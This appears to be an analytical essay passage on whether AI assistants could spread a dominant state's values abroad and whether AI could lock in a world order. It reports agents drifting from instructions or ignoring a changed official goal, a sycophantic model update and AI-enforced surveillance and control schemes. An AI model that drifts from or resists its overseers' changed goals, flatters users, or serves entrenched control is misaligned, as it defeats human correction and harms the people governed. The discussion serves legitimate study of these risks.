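People might resist an assistant more if they knew it came from a rival country. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested this on 403 American adults. They gave everyone the same model, GPT-4o, but introduced it to some as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The model then argued against each person's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

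Participants trusted the good intentions of the supposedly Chinese model less, but it persuaded them about as well as the other one. Across both groups, average agreement with the AI's position rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of this rise may not be persuasion, since the experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison and people with strong opinions often give milder ones when asked again. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two labels, which was precise enough to rule out all but a small difference in persuasion.

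Distrust could still limit a foreign power's influence in ways the experiment did not test. Neither topic set American interests directly against Chinese ones, as an argument about Taiwan would have. Liu and colleagues also paid participants and made them finish the conversation before they could continue, whereas people outside the experiment who distrust Chinese AI may never use it.

Even people who can easily reach a foreign source often ignore it. In an 18-month experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting round Chinese internet censorship. Nearly half never activated it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Some students also received quizzes with prizes for reading such news. They kept reading it after the prizes stopped, and the reading made them more sceptical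 of the Chinese government. The participants attended an elite university, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary citizens.

### From one opinion to a political culture

A political culture is much broader than an opinion on one policy. It includes whether losing candidates accept defeat, whether officials expect to obey judges, and how far people think children should defer to their parents. Someone's opinion of a housing policy could move 13 points without changing any of these attitudes.

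Assistants might also influence people without arguing. Most people use them for practical help, and practical advice can contain values. For example, a mother in Lahore who asks how to deal with a disobedient son may get suggestions based on the idea that a child should be free to question his parents. She might not notice anything foreign or political about them. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of unplanned influence when 935 American voters discussed the presidential candidates with models that had not been instructed to persuade them. The voters' support shifted towards Joe Biden, whom the models tended to favour.

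*Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI has an advantage over human persuaders because it never tires and can contact a person as often as works best. Whether repeated contact has a lasting effect depends on how quickly the effect of each conversation fades. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person ten points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect just after each conversation then rises towards a limit of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If the conversations stopped, it would almost disappear within six months.

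If two points from each conversation were permanent, 25 conversations would move the person 50 points, enough to turn many opponents into supporters. The 1.9 points that remained in the September 2026 survey are more than the first calculation would leave after ten months, so some of the effect may last. But later conversations may mostly repeat arguments the person has already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

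Four decades of communist control over schools and newspapers changed what East Germans expected of government without making most of them loyal to the ruling party. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, and estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. Yet East Germans voted decisively against the former ruling party at their first free election, in 1990.

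Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with people around Dresden who could not. The viewers were more satisfied with the communist regime, apparently because the programmes made life under it more bearable. A foreign AI assistant that helps with homework and recipes might likewise make its users more content with their own government.

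Users may also prefer assistants that agree with them, and companies have a commercial reason to please them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering and agreeable. An agreeable assistant would tend to reinforce what both a Saudi conservative and a Californian liberal already believe, whatever its developer's government wanted.

Other governments can restrict the choice of assistants or offer their own. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and acted against DeepSeek in 2025. Yew and colleagues report that foreign models' answers to politically charged questions have encouraged Taiwan and South Korea to seek their own models. Singh and Sengupta list local languages, values and cultural priorities among the four elements of sovereign AI, and describe a desire in India to slow the westernisation of its social and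 moral life. The Arabic models that Buyl and colleagues tested gave conservative ratings, which suggests that regional models can differ from American ones in more than language.

This competition would matter less if one state's assistants were much better than all others. A doctor in Jakarta who disliked an American model's politics might still use it because it made fewer diagnostic mistakes, and her children might use it for school. The dominant state could also deny chips or computing power to companies that offered rival assistants.

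An AI-dominant state that tried to change what people believe would have to avoid driving users away. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, after what the company called an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed the same day. A small change in the advice Grok gave to parents would have been much harder to notice.

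## Why earlier orders ended, and whether AI would prevent it

A state that used AI to change foreigners' beliefs would have to stay dominant long enough for the new beliefs to take hold. Rome dominated the Mediterranean for about six centuries, and Britain led the world for little more than one. Rivals, rising costs, succession fights and changes in domestic opinion each helped end or transform their orders. Some writers think AI could remove all these causes.

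### Rivals and rising costs

Britain's industrial lead disappeared as other countries adopted its methods. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and the United States about four times as much. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that an international order becomes less stable as a challenger approaches the leader's strength, and the German challenge before 1914 fits his theory well.

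In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy attributed the decline of leading states to the cost of their commitments abroad. A leading state takes on bases, allies and colonies while its economy is strong. When its share of world production falls, it keeps those commitments, so it spends a larger share of its income on defence and invests less, which slows growth further. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch". Reason's *Past Our Prime?* (1988) quotes his warning that American obligations were "far larger than the country's power to defend them all simultaneously".

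Events soon seemed to refute Kennedy. As Cox (2023) recounts in *For over 30 years, Paul Kennedy’s The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, the Soviet Union collapsed, Japan's boom ended and the American economy grew strongly for most of the 1990s. The historian Piers Brendon later complained that Kennedy had expected Japan to keep booming. An essay on History News Network replies that such forecasts were a minor part of the book. Kennedy's defenders also point to the Soviet Union, which fits his theory much better than America does. But the theory is hard to test if every collapse confirms it and no survival counts against it because the collapse may only be delayed.

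Britain's record only partly supports the view that military costs bring down dominant states. Just before 1914, Britain spent about 3 per cent of its national income on defence, which was hardly ruinous. The two world wars did far more damage, and by 1946 the public debt was about two and a half times national income. In one week of February 1947, the government set a deadline for leaving India and told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey. Rome lost revenue because it lost territory. After the Vandals took Carthage in 439, the western emperors no longer had the taxes from some of their richest provinces to pay for an army that could recover them.

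Patel and colleagues tried to date America's decline by fitting curves to the rise and fall of 29 empires and projected a turning point between 2032 and 2067. Their curves measure territory, which has never been the main source of American power, so the dates deserve little weight.

### Fights over the succession

Rome never found a reliable way to choose an emperor. Between 235 and 284 more than twenty men held the title, and most of them died violently. Generals took troops from the frontiers to fight one another, which let Persian and Germanic armies in. Britain and the United States mostly avoided this problem because defeated leaders left office peacefully. But this also meant voters could reverse a policy the previous government had thought essential, as they did before the American retreat of 2025–26.

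### Rome's conversion

Rome's own values also changed as Christianity spread from Judaea, a province whose revolts Rome had crushed. The sociologist Rodney Stark supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in 40 CE and about 6 million, a tenth of the empire's people, by the reign of Constantine in the early fourth century. According to the Ehrman Blog's *Were Christians Statistically Insignificant in the First 200 Years*, this requires growth of about 40 per cent a decade. At that rate, there would have been about 220,000 Christians in 200, or fewer than one person in 250, and more than 6 million a century later.

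The starting and final numbers are both guesses. The historian Keith Hopkins, who used Stark's figures, called his own methods "frankly speculative" (Hopkins 1998). Christianity Today's *Empire Within Empire* puts the Christian share at 5 to 10 per cent around 300 and stresses how much it varied between provinces. Britain had hardly any Christians, while some provinces had so many that their disputes disturbed the peace.

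In 303 the emperor Diocletian began a severe persecution of Christians. Constantine converted in 312, and toleration followed in 313. Macmillan's *The Spread of Christianity, 300–600* describes how Christian emperors paid for the Church and stopped the subsidies to the old cults. In 380, 77 years after the persecution began, Theodosius made Christianity the official religion and required people to follow it.

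Christians were still a minority when Constantine converted, but it is unclear how much of their later success was due to him. If their numbers had kept growing by 40 per cent a decade, they would have become a majority by about 350 without his help, although growth usually slows as fewer people remain to convert. The emperor Julian tried to restore the old gods from 361 but died on campaign in 363, and nobody knows whether he would have succeeded with thirty more years.

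Conversion to Christianity changed the beliefs that Rome spread but did not end its power. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome's fall, partly blamed Christianity for weakening the empire, but the eastern half was at least as Christian as the western half and lasted until 1453. Anyone trying in 100 CE to predict which beliefs Rome would leave to Europe would have named its gods rather than Christianity.

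### Changes of mind in Britain

Britain also turned against slavery, which it had once spread. In the late eighteenth century its ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country's. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. The navy spent decades seizing other countries' slave ships. Britain was the leading sea power throughout, so weakness does not explain the change.

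Opinion about the empire itself changed later and less completely. In March 1959, guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death. Enoch Powell, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that Britain could not have one standard of conduct at home and another in Africa. Yet voters re-elected the Conservatives that October with a larger majority. Iain Macleod, the new colonial secretary, then moved Britain's East African colonies towards independence faster than his predecessor had planned.

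In *The Absent-Minded Imperialists* (2004), the historian Bernard Porter argues that most Britons had never cared much about the empire. If he is right, indifference did as much as hostility to make withdrawal easy. Financial strain, colonial resistance and American pressure also pushed Britain to withdraw after 1945, so historians cannot isolate the effect of public opinion.

Portugal was poorer than Britain, but its dictators did not have to win free elections, and from 1961 they fought to keep their African colonies. The war ended after Portuguese officers who were tired of it overthrew the regime in 1974. The dictators could ignore voters but still needed soldiers, a limit that automated armies might also remove.

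### The argument for lock-in

Nick Bostrom's "singleton" is an order that none of these causes could end. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine. An AI-dominant state would not qualify if its rivals kept their nuclear weapons.

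Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first wrote in 2022, is the fullest case that such an order could last. They argue that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

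The argument starts with how an institution stores its founders' values. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An institution could instead store an entire AI mind that understood the founders' values and could answer new questions. Keeping several digital copies would also let it correct errors. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about a piece of data, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and this step of the argument assumes that the stored mind had the right values to begin with.

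The institution would then need AI systems that acted on those values. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could use AI of roughly human ability, test it for years and ban more capable systems that it did not trust. It could also keep values from drifting as the AI learned, by regularly resetting each system to a tested state and starting fresh copies of the original to judge hard cases. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting such copies to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A very cautious institution could also forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress, to avoid questions its founders had not considered.

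Keeping copies in many places would protect the system from earthquakes and fires. It would even survive an asteroid that blocked out the sun, since machines could run on nuclear power. This assumes that no single fault or cyberattack could reach every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control would be needed.

The last requirement is that no outsider can overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so strikes and mutinies could not stop it. These systems could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power comparable to a human brain. At that price, a separate AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year,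 or seven times the world's output. A hundredfold fall in the price would reduce this to 7 per cent of output, and computing has sometimes become that much cheaper within a decade. They also doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary.

Together, these steps would remove all of the historical causes. No rival could catch up, and costs would be small compared with the institution's wealth. A ruler that never aged would need no successor, though it is unclear how much this matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Finally, a leader could not change the official values, as Constantine changed Rome's, unless the system allowed it.

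### Whether values can be stored and kept

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he calls lock-in a weak point of that case. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that living forever does not keep values stable. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software decays even though its code can be copied perfectly.

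Software often decays because the machines and programs around it change, so an institution that stopped all such change might avoid the decay. But stagnation is safe only if no rival keeps advancing. The second step of the argument therefore depends heavily on the last step.

Tests of current AI agents give mixed evidence about whether they drift from their goals. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted from its instructions in some long tasks. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated that report's main experiment with newer models. They told agents to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, then sent messages urging the agents to favour companies with low emissions. The newer models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini did not.

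When other models took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record, several of them continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The plan to reset AI officials may therefore not stop drift, because a newly reset official would still have to read its predecessor's files. The experiments covered dozens of steps in a simulation, so they cannot show what would happen over centuries with systems built for stability.

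Specifying the values is harder than copying them. An instruction to "preserve democracy" leaves open whether prisoners may vote or whether a court may ban a party. The founders could answer a thousand such questions and still leave out one that matters in 200 years. They might also preserve their own mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI trained in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with its racist and sexist views.

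### Whether rulers would want it, and could finish it

Rulers may not want to bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could never change. An institution could instead resist all changes except those made by a vote or by its ruler. Suppose Diocletian had owned an AI system in 303, when he began persecuting Christians. A system that enforced his values would have stopped Constantine from converting the empire, whereas one that obeyed whoever was emperor would have helped Constantine convert it more quickly. Only the first system locks in values, and a ruler who expects to keep learning has a reason to prefer the second.

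MacAskill thinks a dictator might reflect on his values or give up power, but would be less likely to if nobody could argue with him. Even if he changed his mind, his system might be slow to follow. When Menon and colleagues switched AI agents' official goal from profits to low emissions partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits.

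Factions inside the dominant state would also have to agree on what the system enforced. A president, a legislature, the generals and the company that built the AI might all want different instructions. Unlike the losers of a Roman civil war, who could hope that their sons would try again, the losing factions might never get another chance, which gives every faction a reason to fight before the system is complete. Finnveden and colleagues consider disagreement a much larger obstacle than cost. They suggest that rivals could build an AI to enforce a compromise, but each side would have to be able to check the AI's actual goals.

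The state's lead might also end too soon, since rivals could copy its technology. MacAskill replies that the state would not need permanent security at the start. A government that was safe for 10 years could use that time to make itself safe for 20 more, then 40, until it reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it got there would depend on the chance of failure in each period. Ten such periods would last about 10,000 years, and a government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. The argument works only if the risk in each period keeps falling, even though each period is twice as long as the one before.

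Values could also become harder to change even if no one plans to preserve them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a cycle in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. In the model, this cycle slows changes in values and can lead people to a consensus that suits most groups badly. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real users, but it suggests that a small movement like early Christianity might grow more slowly if most people took advice from systems trained on majority opinion.

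### Persistence without consent

Once a dominant power had gone, its former subjects could usually undo at least part of what it had spread. India could have repealed Britain's penal code from 1947 but did not replace it until 2024, and the new code keeps much of the old text. Jamaica could have replaced its parliament but has kept it. These choices suggest that enough influential people found the institutions useful, or at least not worth the trouble of replacing sooner. This evidence is imperfect, because people may also keep a custom out of habit. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that values can survive long after the institutions that caused them have vanished.

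Under lock-in, the survival of what the state had imposed would not be evidence that people accepted it, because nobody could remove it. Even sincere approval would mean little if the state had designed its population to approve, as MacAskill expects of a future dictatorship. Bostrom notes that a badly governed country can recover today because its people can emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, and other states can overtake it or intervene. A bad singleton could not recover in these ways, because there would be no other states.

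The Belgians kept Napoleon's code after his defeat, though they were free to drop it. If machines had enforced the code ever since, its survival would show that the machines still worked, but not that the Belgians had chosen to keep it.
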